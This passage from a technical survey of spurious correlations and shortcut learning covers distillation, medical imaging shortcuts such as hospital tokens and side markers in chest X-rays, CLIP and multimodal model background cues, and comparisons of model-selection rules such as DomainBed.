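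Ordinary distillation did not pass the teacher's improvement on to a student. Nasery and colleagues explain that adversarial training stabilises the score for the correct label but lets the other scores change erratically, and the student learns from those scores too. DAFT therefore adds a penalty that keeps all the teacher's outputs stable under small changes to the input. The student copies the adversarially trained teacher on examples that teacher classifies correctly, and the original ERM teacher on the rest.

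The table gives average accuracy on new environments over five datasets, including PACS and the wildlife camera images from Beery and colleagues. The teacher was always a ResNet-152, and Nasery and colleagues chose hyperparameters by leave-one-environment-out validation.

| Student | ERM, no teacher | Ordinary distillation | DAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 56.2% | 60.9% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 64.5% | 66.9% |
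| ResNet-152 | 65.7% | 67.8% | 68.3% |

For the smallest student, ordinary distillation from a larger ERM network accounted for 4.7 of the 6.3 points gained. DAFT's changes to the teacher added between 0.5 and 2.4 points. DAFT depends on ERM having already learned the core cue because, unlike Bonsai, it does not search for cues that the teacher missed.

### When a student picks up a spurious cue

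Distillation can also make a model less robust. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) cites several earlier findings that distillation lowers accuracy on minority groups. It also distinguishes two sources of the spurious correlations that a teacher's labels can pass to the student: the data that trained the teacher and the data that the teacher labels for the student.

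*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) tests whether the effects of methods against spurious cues survive distillation. The experiments used ERM and eight other methods, including Deep Feature Reweighting, with image and text models of several sizes. The datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and QQP, a set of duplicate and non-duplicate question pairs. The main measure is the gap between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the worst group or, for text, on a test set built to be hard.

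Students generally did worse than their teachers on the hard data and agreed with them less often there than on familiar data. A larger teacher did not reliably help. For the smallest student trained with ERM, replacing a medium-sized teacher with a larger one widened the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Distillation worked best when teacher and student were similar in size.

Part of this difference arises because students are smaller, so Cheng and colleagues also compared them with networks of the same size trained without a teacher. Distillation improved accuracy on familiar data but barely changed accuracy on the hard data, by about one point or less on the text datasets. The wider gap therefore comes mainly from better results on familiar data and is only weak evidence that distillation made the students rely more on spurious cues. It does show that a method's robustness does not automatically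 transfer to a student. To improve this transfer, they propose adding high-quality training data, distilling repeatedly, or initializing the student with the teacher's weights.

A student can depend on a spurious cue even when its teacher ignores it. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) distilled large ImageNet networks into small ones that only had to distinguish five kinds of bird, including flamingos and cranes. They placed a handwritten digit in a corner of none, half or all of the distillation images, with a different digit for each kind of bird. The digits in the test images were random. The teachers had been trained on ordinary photographs and scored at least 97% regardless of the digits.

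The table compares ordinary distillation, which matches only the teacher's outputs, with SubDistill, which also matches the parts of the teacher's internal layers that matter most for the task. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Teacher and student | Outputs only: no digits | Outputs only: half | Outputs only: all | SubDistill: no digits | SubDistill: half | SubDistill: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
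| ResNet-18 to smaller ResNet-18 | 90.8% | 83.9% | 45.6% | 93.6% | 91.7% | 86.4% |
| WideResNet-101 to MobileNetV4 | 90.0% | 62.7% | 32.0% | 96.8% | 92.7% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 to EfficientFormerV2 | 91.9% | 72.7% | 24.0% | 96.4% | 92.1% | 58.3% |

When every distillation image carries a matching digit, a student can reproduce nearly all the teacher's predictions from the digit alone, so the teacher's bird features have little effect on the student. Bonsai's student avoids this problem on Coloured MNIST because the two discovered networks disagree on about a third of the images. Matching the internal layers served a similar purpose in Chormai and colleagues' experiment, because a digit alone cannot reproduce all the activity that a photograph of a bird produces in the teacher.

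SubDistill still lost 7 to 38 points when every image had a digit. Chormai and colleagues also chose each method's settings on validation images with random digits, like those in the test. A developer with only the contaminated images could not have chosen settings this way, because a student that relies on the digits would score well on those images.

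## Observation of models trained on ordinary data

Chormai and colleagues deliberately put digits in the corners of their pictures. Chest X-rays can contain a similar cue that nobody planned. Radiology technicians place a metal token in the corner of the X-ray to mark the left or right side of the body, and the tokens look different at different hospitals. If one hospital has far more patients with pneumonia, its token predicts the disease. Researchers have to discover this cue before they can test whether a network relies on it.

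### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Labels taken from radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University. The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays and tested it on new patients from all three systems.

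They measured performance by the AUC, which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network scored higher on the combined test set than on either part of it because recognising the hospital raises the score on the combined set. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one therefore reaches an AUC of 0.861 without using any information about the lungs.

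The apparent loss at Indiana comes mostly from this inflated baseline. Within a single hospital system, where the hospital cue is useless, the network scored 0.805 and 0.733, so it ranked patients at Indiana about as well as patients at the hospitals it had trained on.

A second network could identify the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH test images. The metal tokens strongly influenced its answers, but it could identify the system without them. In a sample of NIH images divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% confidence. Blacking out the tokens would therefore leave most of the identifying information in place.

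These results show that the hospital was useful for predicting pneumonia and easy to detect, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC at Indiana |
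|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well at Indiana as at the familiar hospitals. The gap widened as the rates diverged in either direction, which is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. However, the individual Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

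Adding a hospital to the training data may still have helped in the original comparison. The network trained on both collections scored 0.815 at Indiana, while networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone scored 0.725 and 0.756. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but a larger, more varied training set can introduce a spurious cue and still improve accuracy elsewhere.

The problem also arises when a model is trained and tested at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%), so the colour scheme weakly predicted the disease. Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only after looking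 through the images by hand.

### Covid-19 and the markers on the film

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several groups trained networks on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any systematic difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this design with 408 positive images, taken from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse on the first dataset, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

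DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap in performance. Images that appear in scientific papers may show unusually clear signs of disease, so the researchers relabelled the Spanish X-rays, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of Covid-19 in it. The gap remained. Using simpler models did not remove it either, whether they replaced the DenseNet-121 with a simpler convolutional network or with a logistic regression on fixed ImageNet features.

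To find the cues, they computed saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's answer. The maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the side markers, the image edges and the shoulders. They then trained two generative networks to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and back again. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but also added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

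Both techniques suggest cues without measuring their effect, so DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays. In one pair, they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The swap divided the network's odds of Covid-19 for the positive image by about 280 and multiplied its odds for the negative image by about a million. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none had a larger effect on the positive image and four had a larger effect on the negative one. Since nothing else in the images changed, the marker must have caused the change in odds, but one pair cannot establish how much markers matter across the dataset.

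Researchers can also check a dataset for one suspected cue at a time. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "shortcut detectives", networks that each respond to a particular property of an X-ray. If such a network can separate positive from negative cases, the property is a possible shortcut. The networks detected sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, an early dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither cue in three datasets curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues took the positive Spanish X-rays from one of those three, BIMCV, and paired them with negatives from another collection. Combining a dataset that has no sharpness or contrast cue with a second source can still introduce other cues.

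Testing a network on X-rays from new hospitals does not reveal every spurious cue either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, about as well in unfamiliar hospitals as in familiar ones. If more men than women test positive in both groups of hospitals, a network that infers sex from the image keeps some of its accuracy without detecting the disease.

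### Tumour biomarkers and tumour grade

In cancer pathology, many correlations are biological and may hold at every hospital. Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues studied such correlations in a *Nature Biomedical Engineering* paper, which the University of Warwick describes in *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026). They used more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer to examine models that predict biomarkers from microscope images of tumours. A biomarker is a molecular property, such as a mutation in the BRAF gene, that helps doctors choose a treatment.

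BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), an accumulation of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A model might therefore predict the mutation by recognising MSI. Testing the model at another hospital would not reveal this if the mutation and MSI also occur together there, so the researchers measured performance within subgroups of patients.

Suppose, for example, that 20% of tumours have MSI, and that the mutation occurs in half of those and in 5% of the rest. A model that detects only MSI would have an AUC of 0.80 over all the tumours. Its AUC would be only 0.5 within either group, with or without MSI, because it gives every tumour in a group the same score.

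The real models were substantially less accurate within subgroups such as high-grade breast cancers or MSI-positive tumours, so part of their overall accuracy came from differences between the subgroups. This drop does not prove that the models had learned nothing else, and the biomarker may also be harder to recognise in some subgroups than in others.

The researchers also compared the models with tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks. For certain tasks, the models were right in just over 80% of cases, and grade alone was right in about 75%. The models therefore improved on information the hospital already had by only about five percentage points, although the similar accuracy does not show that they were using grade.

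*Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a wider review of 110 studies published up to March 2026, reaches the more optimistic conclusion that models can extract molecular information from routine tissue images. The two findings are compatible, because a model that detects MSI is extracting molecular information, but it is the wrong information for a patient whose treatment depends on BRAF. MSI could even count as a core cue for BRAF under the definition based on stability, so the other objections that Bell and Wang describe matter more here.

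### Screening the data before training

A subgroup test requires a trained model and a suspected cue. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, instead rank the attributes recorded with a medical dataset by how likely they are to mislead any model trained on it. Their method is the forerunner of G-AUDIT, a 2026 tool from an overlapping team. It gives each attribute *A*, such as the presence of a ruler beside a skin lesion, two scores:

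utility = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*)

detectability = *H*(*Â* | *Y*) − *H*(*Â* | *A*, *Y*)

Here *Y* is the diagnosis, *Â* is a network's guess at the attribute from the image, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Utility is the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis. Suppose half of all lesions are malignant, and a ruler appears beside 80% of the malignant ones and 20% of the benign ones. Knowing whether a ruler is present lowers the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the utility is 0.28 bits.

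To estimate detectability, Pavlak and colleagues split the dataset into parts, usually three, and predict the attribute in each part with a network trained on the others. They then measure how much information the predictions give about the attribute among images with the same diagnosis. This restriction matters because a network that cannot detect rulers could still predict "ruler" for every malignant lesion and be right 80% of the time. Its prediction is the same for all malignant lesions, so it gives no information about which ones have a ruler, and the detectability score is zero.

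They tested this by inventing an attribute and assigning it at random, but more often to malignant lesions, without changing the images. Networks predicted the attribute well above chance, which would have suggested that it was visible, but its detectability score was indistinguishable from zero.

In another experiment, the researchers planted artefacts such as image compression in skin photographs and trained models to recognise malignant lesions. They then tested the models on images where the artefact appeared only with benign lesions, reversing its association in training. The method flagged 32 of 36 combinations of artefact and correlation strength. The four it missed all used mild compression, which had almost no effect on the models. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger losses, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. The scores can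 therefore help predict harm, at least for planted artefacts.

Pavlak and colleagues then applied the method to HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images from two sites. The source of the image was the attribute of greatest concern, followed by the patient's skin type, rulers and ink markings. The researchers excluded age, sex and the lesion's location on the body because these are clinically relevant. That decision takes medical judgement, since it is not possible to tell a spurious cue from a core one by the scores alone.

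The method can assess only attributes that someone has recorded. It might have flagged the emergency department's scanners at Mount Sinai if the records had listed the manufacturer, but it could not have discovered the inverted colours by itself. A high score is a warning about the dataset, so a developer still has to test whether a particular model uses the attribute.

### Animals in unusual places

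Web collections rarely include records of how each picture was taken, so researchers who study models trained on them have to infer the cues from the images. CounterAnimal, which Wang and colleagues released in 2024, compares CLIP's accuracy on animals in common and uncommon settings. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* reports that all the CLIP models in the original evaluation lost more than five percentage points of accuracy in the uncommon settings. For two large models, the gaps of about 10 and 6 points barely changed under OCCAM, a method that isolates the object from its background.

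*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) offers an explanation for the part that remains. Its method groups related pixels, masks one group at a time and measures how CLIP's prediction changes. Using this method with a model that outlines objects, the paper attributes the errors on CounterAnimal mainly to differences in viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species. An animal photographed somewhere unusual may also be farther from the camera or facing away from it. CounterAnimal therefore documents a real failure on ordinary photographs, but its accuracy gap overstates how much CLIP depends on backgrounds.

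Changing the background and leaving the animal alone tests the background's effect more directly. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports accuracy when random noise is added to the region of a photograph that contains a known spurious cue. The table shows the results for photographs of loggerhead turtles, with the noise added to a background cue.

| Model | Original photographs | Noise on the background cue |
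|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 23.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 89.2% | 53.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | 76.9% | 46.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 84.6% | 30.8% |

CLIP lost more accuracy than the other ViT-B/32 model, so its web-scale training gave it no advantage on these turtles. But the test covered only one kind of animal, and the noise may have lowered accuracy for reasons unrelated to the missing cue.

### Hydrants without streets

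Multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in text, have much broader training than an ordinary classifier. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *SpurLens*, developed a way to search for their spurious cues without human labelling:

1. Ask GPT-4 for 32 things that often appear in pictures of an object, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and filter out unsuitable ones, such as parts of the object itself.
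2. Use an object detector to score every image for each suggested cue.
3. Take the 50 or 100 images with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest, and ask the model in three different wordings whether it sees the object.
4. Keep the cue with the largest difference in the share of "yes" answers.

The search was run twice, once on images that contain the object and once on images that do not. When the object is absent, every "yes" is a hallucination. Llama-3.2, for example, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. Among images without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random images.

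The table gives the share of "yes" answers, averaged over 100 ImageNet categories or the everyday objects in COCO, a collection of photographs of ordinary scenes.

| Model | ImageNet objects, with cue | ImageNet objects, without cue | COCO objects, with cue | COCO objects, without cue | COCO object absent, with cue | COCO object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 98.4% | 91.7% | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
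| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 83.3% | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 90.6% | 72.9% | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 93.0% | 77.3% | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 83.8% | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, does not consistently improve on the older Qwen2-VL. Its recognition gap is smaller on COCO objects, at 10.5 points compared with 15.2, but about twice as large on the ImageNet objects. Hosseini and colleagues caution against direct comparisons between models, and the search may select a different cue for each one. Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, so its scores are weak evidence about the largest systems of 2026.

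Choosing the largest of many gaps exaggerates the typical effect of a cue, because some gaps are large by chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and found that chance alone did not explain them. People who checked a sample of the detector's decisions agreed with at least 90% of them. But photographs of hydrants without a road may also show smaller or partly hidden hydrants, the same problem as with CounterAnimal.

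They therefore removed the object by deleting the parts of the image that contained it before the model processed them. On COCO, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of images with the cue and 15.1% of images without it. The gap is evidence that the surroundings prompt the answer. The overall rate is harder to interpret because such images are unlike anything in training, and the shape of the missing area may reveal what the object was.

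Telling the models about spurious cues did not solve the problem. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.2 recognised 95.1% of the objects when the cue was present and 84.7% when it was absent. When the prompt named the strongest spurious cue, the figures were 95.2% and 85.6%. Roder and Schweighofer, by contrast, found that telling Qwen3-VL to ignore the background helped it considerably on Waterbirds. That task was to choose between two kinds of bird, whereas the task here was to decide whether an object was present.

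Hosseini and colleagues tested whether the language part of the model was responsible by fitting a linear classifier to the output of a vision encoder, the part that turns an image into features. The classifier had an average gap of about six points, similar to Qwen2-VL's, and they conclude that the bias exists in the encoder itself. However, the experiments on last layers showed that a new linear classifier can pick up a spurious cue from the images used to fit it, so the encoder may not be the only source of this gap.

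### Larger models and broader pretraining

Broad pretraining seems to help against some spurious cues. *From What to How* (2025) measured how well CLIP's scores separate real examples of a category from misleading images, such as those that contain only a spurious cue. CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. CLIP was much less robust to words with two meanings, such as "crane", and to text in the image. A model can therefore become less dependent on backgrounds and still rely on other shortcuts.

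Part of CLIP's advantage depends on its last layer. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compares 89 models on images with many spurious cues and images with few. It measures how much better a model does on the images with few cues than its accuracy on the others would predict. This measure dropped significantly when CLIP's image features were left unchanged and a new last layer was trained on ImageNet. Training only the last layer on a narrower dataset can therefore undo some of the benefit of broad pretraining.

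The same comparison suggests that many weaknesses come from the data that models share. The gaps for individual categories had a correlation of 0.69 between an average pair of models, so if one model relies heavily on the surroundings to recognize a category, another tends to as well. Replacing one model with another may therefore leave many of the same failures.

More data alone does not guarantee less reliance on a cue. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, was more sensitive to the background on Waterbirds than CLIPpy, which was trained on 12 million. The two models differ in more than the amount of data, so this comparison does not show that extra data caused the sensitivity. Isolating the effect of scale would require training models of several sizes on the same data with a known cue.

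### Planted cues in language-model training

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that gives a cleaner test of the effect of scale in language models, although it is not an observation of ordinary data because the researchers planted the cues. In post-training, developers adapt a pretrained language model to follow instructions or solve particular tasks. The experiment covered mathematical reasoning, instructions with constraints and questions about documents, with the spurious correlation set at either 10% or 90%.

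They compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single answers marked as good or bad.

Stronger spurious correlations often, but not always, lowered accuracy. No method was best in all cases. DPO and KTO could be relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, while SFT was more robust on complex tasks that required a lot of context.

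The results for one instruction-following task, which Shuieh and colleagues give separately for three Llama models, show no steady benefit from size.

| Method and strength of correlation | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 10% | 37.4% | 40.4% | 42.4% |
| DPO, 90% | 35.8% | 37.2% | 38.2% |
| SFT, 90% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 31.4% |
| KTO, 90% | 45.0% | 33.0% | 41.6% |

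With DPO, the largest model was the most accurate at both correlation strengths, but its accuracy also fell the most when the correlation rose, by 4.2 points compared with 1.6 for the smallest. With SFT and KTO, the smallest model was the most accurate. These differences are modest and come from one task, so they do not show that larger models are more vulnerable in general, but they are evidence against relying on size to protect against spurious correlations.

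### Cues that come bundled together

Models trained on ordinary data can pick up cues that an experimenter would probably not think to plant, such as an inverted colour scheme or the height of a patient's shoulders in the frame. Ordinary data also show how strong such cues are in practice. The pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2% come from two real archives, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues chose the 10% agreement in their test environment.

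Those rates also show why the effects of differences between hospitals are hard to separate. Mount Sinai's patients were mostly inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, and its labelling procedure counted a case as positive if a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Both probably raised its rate, and both disappear along with its scanners and metal tokens when the network is tested on images from Indiana. Resampling the patients, as Zech and colleagues did, tests the effect of the hospital as a whole, while swapping a marker tests one part of it and leaves all the other signs of the hospital in the image.

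Some cues are so closely tied to medical practice that even data from many hospitals may not expose them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays that show the condition often show a tube as well. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube. It might then do well at every hospital that treats patients this way, yet miss the condition in a newly arrived emergency patient who has no tube. A developer would need X-rays taken before treatment to find this failure.

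## Comparisons of rules for selecting a model

A developer who has no X-rays of untreated patients must choose a model using only the data at hand. Researchers have compared several rules for making this choice. Coloured MNIST shows why no rule can be right in every case.

### Why the training data cannot settle the choice

In Coloured MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other, while shape agrees in 75% in both. Suppose one candidate model uses only colour and another only shape. Their accuracies on pooled validation data are 85% and 75%. Leave-one-environment-out validation gives the same scores, because a colour rule learned in either environment is 80% or 90% accurate in the other. Both selection rules therefore choose the colour model, which has 10% accuracy in the test environment.

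Suppose that colour had agreed with the label in 85% of the test images. The training data would be the same, so both selection rules would again choose colour, which would now be the better choice by ten points. Any rule that uses only the training data makes the same choice in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. The developer therefore needs an assumption about how the test environment relates to the training environments. IRM, for example, assumes that a relation that differs between training environments may change further. But agreement rates of 90% and 80% are just as compatible with a cue whose agreement with the label never drops below 80%.

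Penalising uneven performance does not necessarily help. The colour model's accuracy has a mean of 85% and a standard deviation of five points, so a developer would have to subtract more than two standard deviations from the mean before the shape model scored higher. Even in the colour model's worse training environment, it is more accurate than the shape model, at 80% compared with 75%.

### DomainBed

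Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed test suite, introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, partly because many papers did not report how their hyperparameters were chosen. Some may have been chosen using the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the weights, so a training method without a selection rule is incomplete.

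They compared three rules, each of which relies on a different assumption:

- Pooled validation assumes that the training and test examples follow similar distributions.
- Leave-one-environment-out validation assumes that the training and test environments are all random draws from one larger population of environments.
- Oracle selection needs no such assumption, because it uses labelled test data. To limit this advantage, they let each method check only 20 networks against the test environment, all at the end of training.

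The first version of the study covered nine training methods and seven datasets. It used 20 random hyperparameter settings for each combination of method and test environment, and repeated the whole process three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, which required training 45,900 networks. The table shows the average accuracy of ERM in the withheld test environments.

| Dataset | Pooled | Leave-one-environment-out | Oracle |
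|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Rotated MNIST (digits at six angles) | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 77.4% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| PACS (four visual styles) | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 67.5% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| DomainNet (drawings and photographs) | 41.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% |
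| Average | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |

Pooled validation beat leave-one-environment-out validation by 3.2 points on average, but about four-fifths of that difference comes from Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, the average gap is 0.8 points. Coloured MNIST and the wildlife camera dataset also account for most of oracle selection's advantage. On Office-Home, oracle selection did slightly worse than pooled validation, which is possible because oracle selection excluded earlier checkpoints.

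### How leave-one-environment-out validation can backfire

The Coloured MNIST average combines three tests, since each environment takes a turn as the test environment.

| Colour agrees with label in test | ERM, pooled | ERM, leave-one-out | ERM, oracle | IRM, pooled | IRM, leave-one-out | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.7% | 46.0% | 72.3% | 72.0% | 49.3% | 72.7% |
| 80% | 73.2% | 46.6% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 49.5% | 72.8% |
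| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 65.2% |

In the first row, colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 10% in the other. The overall agreement is about 45%, so colour is almost useless and ERM learns shape. Leave-one-environment-out validation instead trains on only one environment, where colour is a better cue than shape, and tests on the other, where the relation is reversed. A colour rule would score 10% or 20% there, while a network that learned nothing would score about 50%. The selection rule therefore favours hyperparameters with which training fails, which probably explains why the final accuracy is close to chance.

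The last row is the usual version of the test. IRM beat ERM by 35 points under oracle selection but by almost nothing under the other two rules. Some IRM networks largely ignored colour, but neither of those rules could identify them from the training environments. A comparison that used oracle selection for IRM and pooled validation for ERM would have shown a gap of 55 points, 20 of them due to the change of rule.

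### Why ERM matched the specialised methods

No specialised method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point under any of the three rules. With pooled validation, the averages ranged from 65.5% for group DRO to 67.2% for CORAL, compared with 67.0% for ERM. ERM also beat the best earlier published results on four datasets. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7%, compared with a previous best of 84.5%.

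Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the high ERM scores to a larger network (ResNet-50), careful tuning, more training data on Rotated MNIST and strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of each image). They describe augmentation as a way to remove features. Randomly changing the colours in the training pictures, for instance, makes colour a less reliable cue, so the network is less likely to use it. They did not use augmentation on the two digit datasets, where it would have solved the problem being tested.

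The specialised methods may still be useful despite these results. Some might improve more than ERM if given the same tuning and augmentation. The selection rule may also have hidden their benefits, as it did for IRM on Coloured MNIST. In six of the seven datasets, the environments differ mainly in how the images look rather than in how a cue relates to the label, so a method that protects against reversed correlations has less to correct.

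### Later comparisons

In *Moment Alignment*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) reran part of DomainBed with a small vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches. Their method, CMA, penalises differences between environments in the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the last layer. They tried only five hyperparameter settings per method. The table gives averages over five datasets.

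| Method | Pooled | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 67.0% | 68.7% |
| Fishr | 68.6% | 71.2% |
| CMA | 68.3% | 71.5% |

With pooled validation, CMA was only 0.2 points ahead of ERM, but oracle selection increased its lead to 2.3 points. Coloured MNIST accounts for about 1.6 of those points. When colour was reversed in the test, CMA scored 10.0% with pooled validation and 44.3% with oracle selection.

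Chen, Si and colleagues put the oracle results in their main text and argue that oracle selection is the more realistic rule, since few developers would deploy a model without checking it on some data from its new setting. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid basis for a benchmark. The disagreement is partly about how many labels a developer has. A handful of labeled examples may be enough to compare models but not to train one. A developer with thousands should also compare CMA with a network trained on those examples.

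The pattern also appears in data other than pictures. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran 410,400 experiments on recognising activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. The new environment was a different dataset in one set of tests and a different position of the phone on the body in the other. None of the twelve alternatives was significantly more accurate than ERM on average in either set.

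Changing the network so that its filters adapt to each input helped more, raising accuracy on new datasets by 1.4 points. Combining this design with ERM++, a version of ERM that also averages weights over training, raised accuracy by 2.9 points, the most of any combination. But Napoli and Borin ranked the combinations by their accuracy in the test environments, so choosing the top one is a form of oracle selection.

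They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and chose among them by accuracy on people held out from the training environments. This rule recovered 53% of the gain available from an oracle choice of checkpoint when the dataset changed, and 26% when the phone's position changed. Better checkpoints existed in the same training runs, but the validation data did not identify them.

### A selection rule fixed in advance

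Researchers can also overfit the selection rule itself. If they try many rules on the same benchmarks and report the best, its advantage may be due to chance. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) guarded against this by developing a rule on two datasets and then testing it unchanged on two others.

An earlier experiment scored hyperparameters by averaging the mean accuracy across withheld environments and the lowest accuracy on any of them. Compared with pooled validation, this rule changed test accuracy by −0.121 points on PACS (95% interval −1.025 to +0.828) and by −0.344 points on product reviews (95% interval −0.651 to −0.045). The search found settings with high scores, but those settings did no better in the test environment.

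Zaveri then used VLCS and Office-Home to develop a more cautious rule that relies on pooled validation first:

1. Train networks with 64 hyperparameter settings on all the training environments, and keep the 16 settings with the highest pooled validation accuracy.
2. For each of the 16, withhold every training environment in turn and measure accuracy on it. Subtract the standard deviation of these accuracies from their mean.
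3. Average this score over three random seeds and choose the setting with the highest result.

The final networks were trained on all the training environments with five new seeds. The test covered four wildlife camera locations from Terra Incognita and ten car models from SVIRO, a set of computer-generated images of rear car seats. Each of these 14 environments was the target once. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the new rule and pooled validation, with every label weighted equally.

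| | Terra Incognita | SVIRO |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 4 | 10 |
| Mean difference | +0.444 points | −0.251 points |
| Targets with a gain / a loss | 2 / 2 | 3 / 7 |
| Largest gain | +2.725 points | +2.553 points |
| Largest loss | −0.658 points | −4.272 points |

In the main result, which weights the two datasets equally, the new rule gained 0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. If all 14 targets were weighted equally instead, the rule would lose about 0.05 points.

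These results do not show that the two rules are equally good. The interval includes a gain of almost a full point and a loss of more than half a point, either of which could matter to a developer. To show equivalence, a researcher would have to decide beforehand on a margin below which differences are too small to matter, such as half a point, and then find that the whole interval lies within it. Zaveri set no such margin, and this interval would have been too wide for one of half a point.

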